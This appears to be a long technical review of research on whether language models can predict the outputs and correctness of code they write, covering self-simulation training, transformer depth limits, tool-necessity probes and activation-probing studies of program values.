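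Models can also show the opposite bias. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models writing tests for existing code tended to record the code's actual output as the output it should give. When the code was faulty, they built its faults into the tests, which cut the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%. So we can't assume that a model's expected output reflects either the user's goal or what the code does. It depends at least partly on what the model was asked to produce and what information it was given.

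### Training a model to simulate its own programs

Training can make these predictions much more reliable. To make the step-by-step explanations mentioned in the previous section, Maimon and colleagues had Qwen3-32B rewrite records of program runs in ordinary language. They warned the model that a bug might make the code behave differently from what its names suggest, and they discarded any explanation that ended in the wrong output. Unlike the rigid trace format of Code World Model, ordinary language resembles the reasoning that models already write and can cover a long, repetitive loop in one sentence.

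The second stage used reinforcement learning to train output prediction with written reasoning. A correct prediction earned a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. The roughly 143,000 training examples came from solutions to programming-contest problems.

The researchers then tested how well jointly trained models, which had learned both to solve contest problems and to predict outputs, could predict the outputs of their own solutions. They compared these models with versions trained only to predict outputs and with the official release of Code World Model (CWM). DMC is a set of 282 contest problems, and LCB-IO has 287 problems from LiveCodeBench.

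| Model and training | DMC | LCB-IO |
|---|---|---|
| CWM, official release | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| CWM, solving and prediction | 80.2% | 86.5% |
| CWM, prediction only | 85.0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, solving and prediction | 68.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prediction only | 74.6% | 80.1% |

Maimon and colleagues conclude that models can reliably predict the output of their own code, contrary to *The Counterfeit Conundrum*. The scores alone don't quite establish this, because they mix correct and faulty programs. A version of CWM trained to solve contest problems passes the example tests on DMC in 73.4% of its attempts. On similar programs, a predictor that always gave the intended output would be right at least that often, so many of the correct predictions behind the 80.2% score could be guesses at the intended output. Such guesses are harder to make in this set-up, though, because the model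 receives only the code and the input, without the problem or the expected output.

### Choosing and repairing programs

Better evidence comes from using the predictions to choose among programs. A contest problem usually comes with one to four public tests, each an input with its correct output, and the judges hold back further private tests. The model writes several candidate programs. In separate prompts, it predicts what each candidate will print on each public test, and every candidate s gets a score:

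score(s) = number of public tests on which the predicted output of s equals the correct output

The model submits the candidate with the highest score, choosing at random if there is a tie. In the off-by-one example, the script would pass if the model predicted the correct output, 13, but would score lower if it predicted 8. If a model always predicted the intended output, every candidate would get a perfect score, so the choice would be random and accuracy would not improve.

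The paper's summary reports a gain of up to 5.5 percentage points, and its detailed results show a gain of 2 to 8 points over submitting a single solution. The models must therefore have predicted the actual, wrong output of at least some of their faulty programs. CWM's results came close to those from executing the public tests, while the smaller Qwen model's fell further short. The method also works on another model's code. The version of CWM trained only on prediction got 86.1% of outputs right on programs written by Qwen3-32B, and it was good at choosing among those programs.

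A model can also use its predicted outputs to repair a program. It writes the program, then predicts the output on each public test in a separate prompt. Next, it is given the problem, the program, the correct outputs and its predictions together, and either submits the program or writes a new one, for up to ten rounds.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to decide whether typing one string can produce another if the typist may press Backspace in place of any letter. The string "ababa" can produce "ba", but only if the typist presses Backspace while the screen is empty, which has no effect. The model's first program didn't handle this case. The model predicted that the program would print "NO" for every case, identified that the first answer should have been "YES", and found the missing case. It then predicted the right outputs for the new version and submitted it.

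Across all of DMC, these repairs raised the share of programs that passed the private tests from 57.8% to 63.2%, fixing 10.4% of the programs and breaking 5.0%. With real execution instead of predictions, the pass rate was 65.3%. CWM trained only to solve problems, with no repair rounds, reached 60.8%, so the advantage over ordinary training is modest.

Without the special training, the procedure lowered the share of solved DMC problems by 4.8 percentage points for the official CWM and by 10.6 points for Qwen3-32B. In the transcripts, the researchers found that the model had trouble predicting the outputs and ignored the feedback.

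### Predictions that nobody requested

A model can learn to work out what its code really does, but it writes all of these predictions on request, after finishing the program. The contest results give some reason to doubt that models make such predictions unasked. The problem statement includes the public tests and their correct outputs, so a model could check its program against them before submitting. Yet only 56.3% of Qwen3-32B's solutions on DMC passed the public tests, although at least one of ten attempts passed for 79.0% of the problems. In many of the failures, the model probably either made no prediction for those tests or predicted the correct output instead of the one its code would produce. It may also have found some of the errors but failed to fix them.

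Models check their code without being asked when they reason in writing first. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, sorted four models' reasoning by type of activity and found that, when the models wrote new code, most of their reasoning went to planning and checking an implementation. On one problem, Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning for a 12-line function, including 211 tokens of checking after the function was complete. Checking can mean working through an example to its output, or rereading the code against the request, which doesn't require predicting an output.

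It is also unclear how much the later checks matter. Huang and colleagues cut each stored piece of reasoning in half and had Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched off, write a program from the first half alone. These programs were not significantly less accurate than those it wrote from the full reasoning, so any checking in the second half had no detectable effect on whether the code worked.

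## What limits prediction before execution?

A language model can't predict some outputs of the code it writes. The calculation may need more consecutive steps than the model can perform in one forward pass, or the output may depend on information the model doesn't have, such as the current time. Writing out intermediate steps can help only with the first problem.

### Fixed depth and long loops

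Nearly all current language models are transformers, the type of layered network described in the first section. Each model has a fixed number of layers; Llama-3.1-70B, for example, has 80. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, but the layers run one after another, so a single pass has a limited number of consecutive steps. Running a program can take far more steps, since even a two-line loop can repeat a million times.

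The model has to work out a script's output within the depth of one forward pass, unless the script itself contains intermediate results, for instance in a comment. This is true even though writing the script takes many passes. A token's activations at one layer depend only on the layers below, at that token and earlier ones, so the top layer's results can get back to the bottom layer only through the token the model writes.

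In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass by comparing transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate checks whether at least, or at most, a set number of its inputs are 1. For example, a gate that tests for at most three 1s outputs 0 on the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, because four of them are 1. The class TC0 contains the yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve with constant depth and a size that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

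The theorem assumes that each number inside the transformer has on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input. That is enough to identify any position in the text, but too little for one vector to hold a long text in full. Under this assumption, a TC0 circuit can reproduce anything the transformer computes in one pass, so one pass can't solve a problem outside TC0 at every input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

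Suppose a loop swaps values among five variables 1,000 times, in an order its input specifies. Following the swaps one by one takes 1,000 steps. But a network could combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, which leaves 500 rearrangements. Combining those in pairs leaves 250, and after ten rounds a single rearrangement turns the first state into the last.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that this works for every loop with a finite number of states. They write such a loop as

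q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

where q_t is the state after step t, σ_t is the input at that step and δ is the rule for updating the state. For a loop of T steps, a transformer needs a depth that grows only as log T.

Many loops need even less depth. If a loop flips a bit whenever it reads a 1, its final state depends only on whether the number of 1s is odd, and a single layer can compute that. Liu and colleagues proved that a fixed depth is enough, however long the loop runs, if the loop can be decomposed into memory cells and counters that wrap around. A loop that applies arbitrary rearrangements to five values can't be decomposed this way. A transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can handle such a loop at every length only if TC0 equals NC1, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have two inputs and whose depth may grow as log n. NC1 contains every problem in TC0, and most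 researchers believe it contains others too, but no one has proved this.

Whether TC0 equals NC1 appears to be still open. It was open in August 2026, and none of the October and November reports numbered 280 to 327 in ECCC (2026), an online archive for complexity theory, resolves it. Related questions are being answered quickly, though. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post from November, describes Anthropic's machine-checked proof of an algebraic counterpart to P ≠ NP. That proof concerns different classes and doesn't settle this question.

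Merrill and Sabharwal show that one pass can't solve systems of linear equations exactly at every size unless TC0 equals P, the class of all problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. This limit rests on a weaker assumption than one that requires TC0 and NC1 to differ, because TC0 could equal NC1 and still be smaller than P.

These results apply only to sufficiently long inputs, so we can infer little from them about a script of ordinary length. An 80-layer network may well have enough layers for the ten rounds that 1,000 swaps require. The number of possible states is a more practical obstacle, because the pairwise method needs wider layers as that number grows. Five values can be arranged in 120 orders, while a single 64-bit integer has 2^64 possible values.

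### Which loops have shortcuts?

The number of steps in a program therefore says little about how hard its output is to predict. `sum(range(1000))` adds the whole numbers from 0 to 999, which takes 1,000 additions if done one at a time. The formula n(n − 1)/2 gives 499,500 almost at once. This script also repeats one operation 1,000 times:

```
import hashlib
x = b"pear"
for _ in range(1000):
    x = hashlib.sha256(x).digest()
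print(x.hex())
```

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into 256 bits that look random. Here each call performs 64 rounds of mixing, and each round needs the previous round's result, so the script's 1,000 calls take 64,000 rounds in sequence. No known method gets the final value without computing the 999 hashes before it. The pairwise method is useless here because 256 bits can take about 10^77 values.

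| Program | Steps as written | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The letter-counting script | One per word | Compute each word's contribution separately, then add them all at once |
| `sum(range(1000))` | 1,000 | A formula |
| 1,000 swaps among five variables | 1,000 | Ten rounds of combining in pairs |
| SHA-256 applied 1,000 times | 64,000 rounds | None known |

An 80-layer network almost certainly can't have computed the last of these outputs by the time it finishes writing the call. If a probe seemed to find that output at that point, it would suggest a mistake in the experiment.

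A model can also avoid a long calculation by remembering the answer. The benchmark in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* includes the MD5 hash of "hello" as an easy task, since models may have seen the answer in training. One of its hard tasks is to count the steps needed to get from 27 to 1 by halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1. Nobody knows a general formula for such counts, but 27 is a famous starting value, so a model could remember that the answer is 111. Less familiar inputs would be a better test of whether a model calculates.

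Even when a shortcut exists, a network may not learn it. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers to track the states of 19 different loops over 100 steps. For every loop, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences, even for arbitrary rearrangements of five values. But training was unstable, and more complex loops needed deeper networks.

The learned shortcuts were also less reliable on inputs unlike the training data. On the bit-flipping loop, accuracy fell when 1s were more or less common than in training, and it dropped sharply on longer sequences. The networks probably counted the 1s and then looked up whether the count was odd, which fails for counts they had rarely seen. A language model could similarly predict a loop's output well at familiar lengths and fail when the same loop runs for longer.

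Learning was also harder when the training data showed only some of the intermediate states. Transformers then sometimes failed to learn the five-value rearrangements, while a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time, still learned them. Ordinary code is an extreme case because it shows almost no intermediate states.

### What written reasoning adds

Written reasoning removes the depth limit, because later passes can continue from the last state the model wrote down. The number of consecutive steps can therefore grow with the length of the reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to models that don't read their own earlier output. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out intermediate states and attend mainly to recent tokens, the models stayed perfectly accurate on sequences longer than those in training.

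Reliability then limits prediction. If a model worked through the hashing script's 64,000 rounds in writing, with an independent 99.99% chance of getting each round right, its chance of reaching the correct final value would be 0.9999^64,000, or about 0.2%.

Limited depth probably doesn't explain the whole gap between scores with and without reasoning. When Code World Model answered without reasoning first, it was wrong on a third of CRUXEval's short, simple functions, so models evidently predict less accurately than their depth would allow.

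### Results that the code does not determine

Some results depend on facts that are in neither the code nor the rest of the text. The model can still expect something about them:

| Code | What the model lacks | What it can still expect |
|---|---|---|
| `random.randint(1, 6)` | The state of the random-number generator | A whole number from 1 to 6, all equally likely |
| `time.time()` | The current time | A large number of seconds, perhaps to within a year or so |
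| `open("log.txt").read()` | The file's contents, unless it has read them earlier | Lines of text in the style of a log |
| `requests.get(url).status_code` | The server's reply | Probably 200, the code for success |

A model's accuracy at predicting an output can't exceed the probability of the most likely output, given what the model has read. If the code prints a random whole number from 1 to 6, with each equally likely, that limit is one in six, no matter how large the model is or how long it reasons. If the code prints a server's reply, the limit may be well over 90%. This is one reason to expect an agent to predict the results of some commands much more accurately than others.

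If the script first calls `random.seed(7)`, Python's generator will produce the same numbers every time, so a model that knows the algorithm has all the information it needs to predict them. But the algorithm must first fill and mix an internal table of 624 numbers, so the obstacle becomes the length of the calculation.

Unseeded random numbers are a useful control in probing experiments. If a probe predicts them better than chance from activations recorded before the code runs, the result must have leaked into the data.

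### Do models register what they cannot predict?

A model that can't predict a result might still represent the fact that it needs a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* trained probes to detect this need, and they reached AUCs of 0.89 to 0.96. The paper labeled a tool as necessary for a model if the model failed its one attempt at the task without tools.

The tasks come in three categories that roughly match the limits above: calculations that may be too large, facts the model may not know, and procedures that may be too long to follow reliably. Each category has easy, medium and hard versions. Without tools, the models solved on average 69% of the easy versions, 54% of the medium and 16% of the hard. The unknown facts include the properties of invented organisations and the outputs of hash functions with made-up constants. All the tools run offline and always return the same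 result, so the benchmark has no clocks, random numbers or live network replies. The single label also can't show whether a model distinguishes a calculation that is too long from a fact it cannot know.

The probes may partly be detecting surface features of difficult tasks. They reached AUCs of 0.83 to 0.96 within a single difficulty level, so they were doing more than telling easy prompts from hard ones. But each level mixes 15 types of task, and a probe could learn which types a model usually fails. When one model's probe was applied to six sets of ordinary search questions without retraining, its AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not rule out surface cues.

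The models often didn't act on this information. With tools available and no instruction about when to use them, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When the researchers prompted it to first consider whether it needed a tool, it wrote that it would call one but never produced a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured this mismatch with a stricter definition. They ran each model ten times on a question without tools and counted a tool as necessary if it failed even once. They then gave the model a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems, or a search tool for the 817 factual questions of TruthfulQA, and recorded whether it made a call. These are the arithmetic results:

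| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.0% | 3.5% | 38.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.3% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 67.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5% | 30.1% | 8.4% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 32.9% |

The middle two columns are mismatches, and they make up between 26.5% and 54.0% of the problems. On TruthfulQA, the range was 30.8% to 41.8%. Some of these mismatches are debatable, because a model that is right nine times out of ten can reasonably answer without a calculator. The definition also depends on the number of runs. On average, 26% of the arithmetic problems counted as needing a tool with five runs, and 35% did with fifteen.

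About 78% of Qwen3-8B's calculator calls were for problems that it had solved in all ten attempts without a calculator. So a tool call is weak evidence that the model couldn't have produced the answer itself.

To find where the mismatches arise, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. They traced individual questions for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most mismatches, the first probe correctly predicted whether a tool was needed, but the model did not act accordingly. They call this a knowing-doing gap.

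They then made the models follow the first probe, forcing a call when it predicted a need and blocking calls otherwise. The mismatch rates fell on questions the probe had not seen in training. The last column below, worked out from the counts for all the questions, gives the rate for a model that never calls a tool:

| Model and task | Model's own choice | Following the probe | Never calling |
|---|---|---|---|
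| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 42% | 9% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30% | 20% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 38% | 15% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 29% | 16% | 28% |

For Qwen3-8B, most of the improvement on arithmetic comes from making fewer calls, which doesn't require a probe. The Llama results are better evidence that the activations contain information about which questions the model will get wrong.

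It is less clear whether the models "know" this in any stronger sense. In the late layers, at the last token of the question, the two probes' directions are nearly perpendicular. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's representation of need has become disconnected from its decision. But two probes can use perpendicular directions and still make related predictions, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Interventions give firmer evidence about the decision. Pushing activations along the direction for calling a tool reversed between 66% and 100% of the mistaken choices, depending on the model and task. The researchers did no such test for the need direction, so they describe that finding as correlational.

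## Do activations hold the values a program will produce?

The letter-counting script takes so few steps that a large model could have worked out 13 by the time it completes the call. To find out whether models work out such results before the code runs, researchers have trained probes to read program values from activations. The results depend a good deal on which token the probe reads and on how much information about the values is already in the prompt.

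### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard ran the experiment closest to the question, probing a model while it wrote programs. Each training example has five pairs of 8-by-8 grids, each pair showing a grid before and after a program runs, followed by the program. The programs contain 6 to 10 commands that move or turn a robot, or add or remove a marker, with no loops or conditions. They trained the 350-million-parameter model only to predict the next token of such examples. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

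The examples show where the robot starts and ends, but not where it is in between. To test whether the activations track these intermediate states, Jin and Rinard saved the activations just before the model wrote each command and averaged them over the layers. They then ran the commands to get the true states and trained probes to predict these states from the activations. A probe's score is the geometric mean of its accuracies for direction, position and obstacles.

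The "current state" is the result of the command the model is about to write, so even that score measures a short prediction. The largest probe, a small network with two hidden layers, scored 82.3% on it. In the second half of training, the probes' scores rose together with the share of correct programs.

Recall from training can't explain all of this. Every training program had at least six commands, so the training data never included the result of a shorter one. Yet the largest probe recovered the robot's position 93.3% of the time after one command and 74.9% after five. After eight commands, its accuracy was 62.9%. Accuracy would decline like this if the model followed the program step by step and its errors built up.

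To check that the probe wasn't executing the commands itself, Jin and Rinard used the control from the first section, which changes what the commands mean. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "move, turn right, move". The robot ends up one square north and one square east, or one square north and one square west if "turn right" now means "turn left". An activation that only encodes the three commands is equally useful for finding either position. If the activation instead stores "one north, one east", a probe can read the first position directly but has to learn to mirror it to get the second.

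The new probes did worse, but the drop was small for large probes, which can do more of the conversion themselves. The largest probe's score fell from 82.3% to 80.6% when left and right were swapped, and to 76.1% when all five commands were reassigned.

There is a complication, because the prompt contains the final grids. Under the original meanings the program leads to those grids, and under the new meanings it usually doesn't. The original probes could therefore benefit from information about the outcome that was of little use to the new ones. In an appendix, Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones and fed the model existing programs, one command at a time. These are the largest probe's scores with the original meanings:

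| State to predict | Final grids shown | Final grids hidden |
|---|---|---|
| After the second-to-last command written | 85.4% | 81.6% |
| After the last command written | 85.6% | 82.5% |
| After the next command | 82.3% | 63.8% |
| After the next two commands | 79.2% | 56.7% |
| After the next three commands | 77.3% | 53.9% |

The drop in the last three rows is expected, because the model can't determine which commands are coming when the final grids are hidden. It suggests that much of the model's ability to predict ahead in the normal set-up comes from being given the robot's destination. A model writing the letter-counting script doesn't have this help, because it hasn't been told that the answer is 13. But the whole script is in the text by the end of the call, so the second row is the better comparison, and there the probe loses only three points.

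The control is less convincing when the grids are hidden, though. For the state after the last command written, the largest probe scored 82.4% with left and right exchanged, almost the same as with their original meanings, and a linear probe lost 0.7 points. Jin and Rinard point out that this test is hard to pass because a mirrored path is easy to derive from the original. Reassigning all five commands lowered the largest probe's score to 77.7%, but it also made the language harder to follow, because four of the reassigned commands turn the robot, compared with two of the original ones. The activations may hold the robot's state, or they may partly hold a record of the commands, from which a strong probe can work out the state.

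### Values scattered across the text

A model can also solve a program when no single vector gives away the program's state. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer model from scratch on programs that do nothing but assign values to variables. A full program has 16 assignments and a last line that asks for one variable. Here is a shorter one:

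```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, because z takes its value from q and q takes its value from b. The line about k is a distraction. After training, the model answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

Wu and colleagues used linear probes to test whether such a model keeps a table of all the variables and updates it after every line. At the end of each line, a probe for each of the 26 letters predicted either the variable's digit or that it had none yet. In the best layer, the probes got 30.87% of the assigned values right, compared with about 10% for guessing digits at random. They got 8.90% of the complete tables right.

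The researchers then traced the number through the network. They ran the model on a second copy of the program that started from a different number, say 5 instead of 8, and copied the vector at one layer and token from that run into the original run. If the answer changed to 5, that vector carried the number.

In many programs, the number moved along the chain of assignments. It went from the "8" to the "b" in `q = b` and then to the "q" in `z = q`, mostly in layers 6 to 9, before reaching the question and the final token. A handful of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, were responsible for most of this movement. When the answer was in the first line, the model usually moved the number straight to the final token, a shortcut it had learned early in training. In the longest chains, with four assignments, the researchers could trace the number only partway.

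The model probably resolves many assignments that the final question doesn't depend on, although it doesn't gather the results in one place. Wu and colleagues suggest that it tracks only the values it needs, but the prompt doesn't show which values those are until the last line. When the model resolves `q = b` to 8, the question could still be about z or k.

The individual vectors hold the numbers in a simple form. When the researchers swapped only the 10 components of a vector that best predicted the number, the answer changed as intended in 92% of cases.

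The same could be true of the letter-counting script. The 4 for "pear" might be stored near one token and the 5 for "apple" near another, with no vector that holds 13 until the model has to state the total. A probe on the last token of the call would then fail, even though the model had already counted the letters in each word.

### From readable to usable

When a prompt does ask for the value, researchers can watch the answer form at the last token. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, did this for 16 open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. (An earlier version of this study supplied the CRUXEval scores for older models in the second section.) They generated 24,300 short Python programs of six kinds, each with a single digit as its result. Here is one in the same style, which updates two variables four times:

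```
def advance(x, y, rounds):
    for _ in range(rounds):
        x, y = y, x + 1
    return x

answer = advance(2, 6, 4)
# The value of answer is "
```

The pair (x, y) starts at (2, 6) and becomes (6, 3), (3, 7), (7, 4) and then (4, 8), so the function returns 4. The prompt ends where that 4 should appear, and the researchers study the last token's vector after every layer.

The first, called Availability, is whether a linear probe can read the correct digit. They train one probe per layer. Each has eleven possible outputs, the ten digits and "not a single digit", so it doesn't have to output a digit when it detects none.

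The second is whether the model's own later layers can get the digit from that vector without seeing the code. Chen and colleagues call this Readiness and test it with context-stripped decoding:

1. The model reads the full prompt, and the researchers save the last token's vector after some layer, say the fifteenth.
2. They start a new run on a prompt that contains only the final comment line, without the program.
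3. After the fifteenth layer of this run, they replace the last token's vector with the saved one.
4. The remaining layers finish the run and give a score to each possible next token.
5. The researchers subtract the scores that the short prompt produces without any replacement, because on its own it strongly favours the digit 1.

If the correct digit now has the highest score, the saved vector passes. The researchers then find two layers for each program:

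available = first layer where the probe is right

ready = first layer where the probe and context-stripped decoding are both right

They call the interval between the two Brewing. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Brewing lasted an average of 10.7 of the model's 28 layers, or 38%. Across the sixteen models, it took up between 24% and 42% of the layers.

The definitions account for some of this gap. Readiness requires the probe to be right as well, so it can never come before Availability. A single lucky guess by a probe in an early layer also makes the gap longer. But when Chen and colleagues required the probe to be right in two or three layers in a row, the average gap was still around ten layers.

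A probe's success also doesn't mean that the model has worked out the result, because the answer may already be in the prompt. One of the six kinds of program passes a digit along unchanged. Probes on these programs first succeeded about 10% of the way through the network, compared with 19% for programs that do arithmetic.

### How answers get lost

Chen and colleagues sort programs into four outcomes, depending on whether the vector ever becomes ready and on what follows. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on four kinds of program, leaving out the 2% to 6% where the probe was never right:

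| Outcome | Ever ready? | What follows | Loop | Unrolled loop | Arithmetic | Function calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Yes | The model gives the correct digit | 35.5 | 28.0 | 26.2 | 27.7 |
| Overprocessed | Yes | The model gives a wrong answer | 31.1 | 26.7 | 35.6 | 28.9 |
| Misresolved | No | Late layers settle on a wrong digit | 9.5 | 10.4 | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| Unresolved | No | Late layers settle on no digit | 23.8 | 34.9 | 26.7 | 39.6 |

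In more than a quarter of these programs, then, the model had the right digit in a usable form and still gave a wrong answer. To test this interpretation, the researchers took the vector from the layer where the digit first became ready and mixed it back in two layers later, at a strength of 30%. This corrected an average of 47.8% of the overprocessed answers they tried. It also spoiled some answers that had been right: 4% for the programs that pass a digit along and 40% for arithmetic.

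The unresolved programs are harder to interpret. Although the vector never became ready, 17.7% of the final answers were right, counting programs where the probe always failed, compared with 10% for guessing. In the full prompt, the last token can still draw on the code in every layer, which context-stripped decoding prevents.

Different kinds of difficulty lead to different failures. Increasing the number of arithmetic steps from two to four raised the overprocessed share from 25.4% to 47.5%. Increasing the nesting of function calls from one level to three raised the unresolved share from 19.1% to 57.4%. In both cases the probe first succeeded at about the same depth in the model as before, so the probe results alone would hardly have shown that the programs had become much harder for the model.

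Comparing loops with unrolled code supports the same point with matched programs. Unrolling a loop means writing out its body once for each repetition, so the example above would contain the line `x, y = y, x + 1` four times. The calculation and the answer don't change, and the probe finds the digit at a similar depth in both versions. But the unrolled version is less often ready, and the model gets it wrong more often.

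For programs with two linked variables, Chen and colleagues traced the difference to the last few layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Copying the MLP outputs of layers 25 and 26 from the loop run into the unrolled run closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct digit's score, but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying from layer 26 alone closed 59.8% of the gap, and the same copy from an unrelated program closed 29.5%, so about half of the single-layer effect was specific to the matching program. It is unclear why these layers help the loop version more. In other model families, different components produce related effects in late layers.

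All answers in this study are single digits. In a pilot with 200 programs that had two-digit results, like the 13 in the letter-counting example, the tens digit also became available before it was ready. The ones digit behaved similarly as long as the tens digit was correct.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) studies models that write out their working for maths problems. At the equals sign of each step, probes in the later layers could read the number the model was about to write, and separate probes could read the correct result. In both this study and the one by Chen and colleagues, the model has to state the value next. At the end of a tool call it doesn't, because the interpreter supplies the next text. Models may therefore not compute the value at all at that point, even if they reliably compute it when they have to write it down.

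### Numbers that are already in the prompt

Ordinary code poses another problem for probes, because a variable's final value often appears in the program's text. Suppose a program contains the numbers 3, 5 and 9, and a variable ends up as 5. A probe that can only detect which numbers are in the text, and picks one of them at random, will be right one time in three without any information about what the program does.

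In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) use 1/K as the main baseline for a probe to beat, where K is the number of candidate values in the prompt. They ran standard solutions to short Python problems and recorded the final value of a variable. Four code models gave this value correctly 70% to 75% of the time. Ravulapalli and Chadha were interested in the cases the models got wrong, because a probe that is right in those cases might show that a model's activations contain a value the model doesn't output.

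On all four models, the probes showed no clear advantage over picking a value from the prompt, which would be right about 31% of the time. On three of the models, they scored only 0.9 to 1.2 times that baseline. Their scores on those three were 2.8 to 3.7 times the 10% expected from guessing among all ten possible values, well above the threshold of twice chance that the researchers had registered in advance.

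Weak evidence suggested that the probes picked up more than the text. Their output matched the variable's true final value 25% of the time and the most recent value 12% of the time. An intervention was inconclusive. Pushing the activations towards the value the probe had read corrected some of the models' wrong answers, but so did pushing them towards a wrong value. For the DeepSeek model, the rates were 49% and 33%. In the same team's experiments with made-up word pairs, pushing towards a wrong value had always done harm.

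In two further tests, probes also recovered values written in the text better than values that had to be computed. In a task about the contents of boxes, probes recovered the initial contents 54% to 87% of the time and the updated contents at most 29% of the time. On CRUXEval, at the point where the model should answer, probes recovered the function's input at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance and its output at 2.7 to 5.1 times chance. Ravulapalli and Chadha consider the main CRUXEval test inconclusive because they had wanted at least 40 wrong answers per model and got between 7 and 12.

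In one successful test, six models had to track a variable through Python programs built so that its value couldn't simply be copied. When a model got the value wrong, a probe found the correct value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the 1/K baseline. So activations can hold a correct program value that the model fails to report.

That doesn't mean the value was hidden from the model's output. In 29% to 41% of these errors, the correct value was the model's second choice, and the probe never did better than the model's own scores for the candidate values. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small example of how this can happen. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1, and let a model score the two labels as follows:

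score of label 0 = 0

score of label 1 = Z − 2

The second score is either −2 or −1, so the model always chooses label 0 and is wrong whenever Z is 1. But Z can still be read from the second score, so even a probe that is right on every one of these errors finds no information beyond what the output scores contain. Comparing a probe with the output scores is harder at the end of a tool call, because the model's scores there are for the token after the call, not for possible results.

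The letter-counting script is a good test case by this standard, since the number 13 doesn't appear in it.

### At the moment of the call

No published study seems to have probed a large model, as it completes a tool call, for the specific value that the tool will return. Researchers have trained probes on tool use, but to detect other things. *Structured but Silent* (October 2026), a study of how models represent the abilities a task requires, lists earlier work on whether a model needs a tool, when it should call one and whether it is likely to choose wrongly.

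*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* uses a method close to what this question requires, storing the last token's vector for 750 requests to each of 18 models, but its probes detect faulty calls rather than the values a program will produce. Other probes predict whether code will pass its tests, and those in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) do so from the prompt alone.

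The closest evidence from a large model is a single episode in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic's report on the tests it ran before release. The model was given a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the researchers had set up a tool that returned 492. The model answered 491 anyway. To find out why, the researchers used an attribution graph, which traces an output back through the network's features. Features are patterns in the activations that researchers have matched to concepts.

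The graph contained two competing influences, one from a feature for numbers ending in 92 in the tool's result and a stronger one from a feature for numbers ending in 91 in the user's message. The feature for 91 had been active since the model read the problem, before it called the tool. This is evidence that the model used the number it had computed, which a successful probe would not provide.

This is still only one case, and the researchers examined it because the model had behaved oddly. They would not have noticed a number that the model computes in advance but never uses. The feature they found also covers only the last two digits.

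The model had computed the correct answer to the problem, which was different from what the tool would return. It did this while reading the question, before writing a tool call. If the tool had been a script the model had written with an off-by-one error, the model's activations could have held the same number, which would have matched what the user wanted instead of what the script would print.

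## Do activations show whether the code will work?

Whether code works is a yes-or-no question, so it is easier to probe for than the number a script will print. Researchers have trained probes to answer it before the model writes any code, when it reads a finished function, after it completes a tool call, and throughout an agent's run. Most of these probes clearly beat guessing, but it is less clear whether they detect how a particular program will behave or only that the model usually fails at similar tasks.

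### Before the model writes anything

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco gave 444 easy, medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems to Qwen3-4B. Di Cicco saved the activations at the last token of each prompt, then let the model write a solution and ran it against the problem's tests. The model passed on 40.1% of the problems. A linear probe predicted each result from the saved activations, with a mean AUC of 0.881 over 50 random splits of the problems.

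Prompt length alone predicts the results with an AUC of 0.657. To remove its influence, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to predict each of the vector's 2,560 numbers from prompt length, then subtracted the predictions. A probe trained on the remainder still had an AUC of 0.842.

Length is a crude measure of difficulty, though. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on LiveCodeBench with a stronger baseline, which predicts success from the words in the problem statement and gives more weight to rare ones. A problem counted as solved if at least one of five attempts passed. The best probe scored 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the word baseline and at most 0.64 for length. The wording of the problems may therefore explain much of Di Cicco's result.

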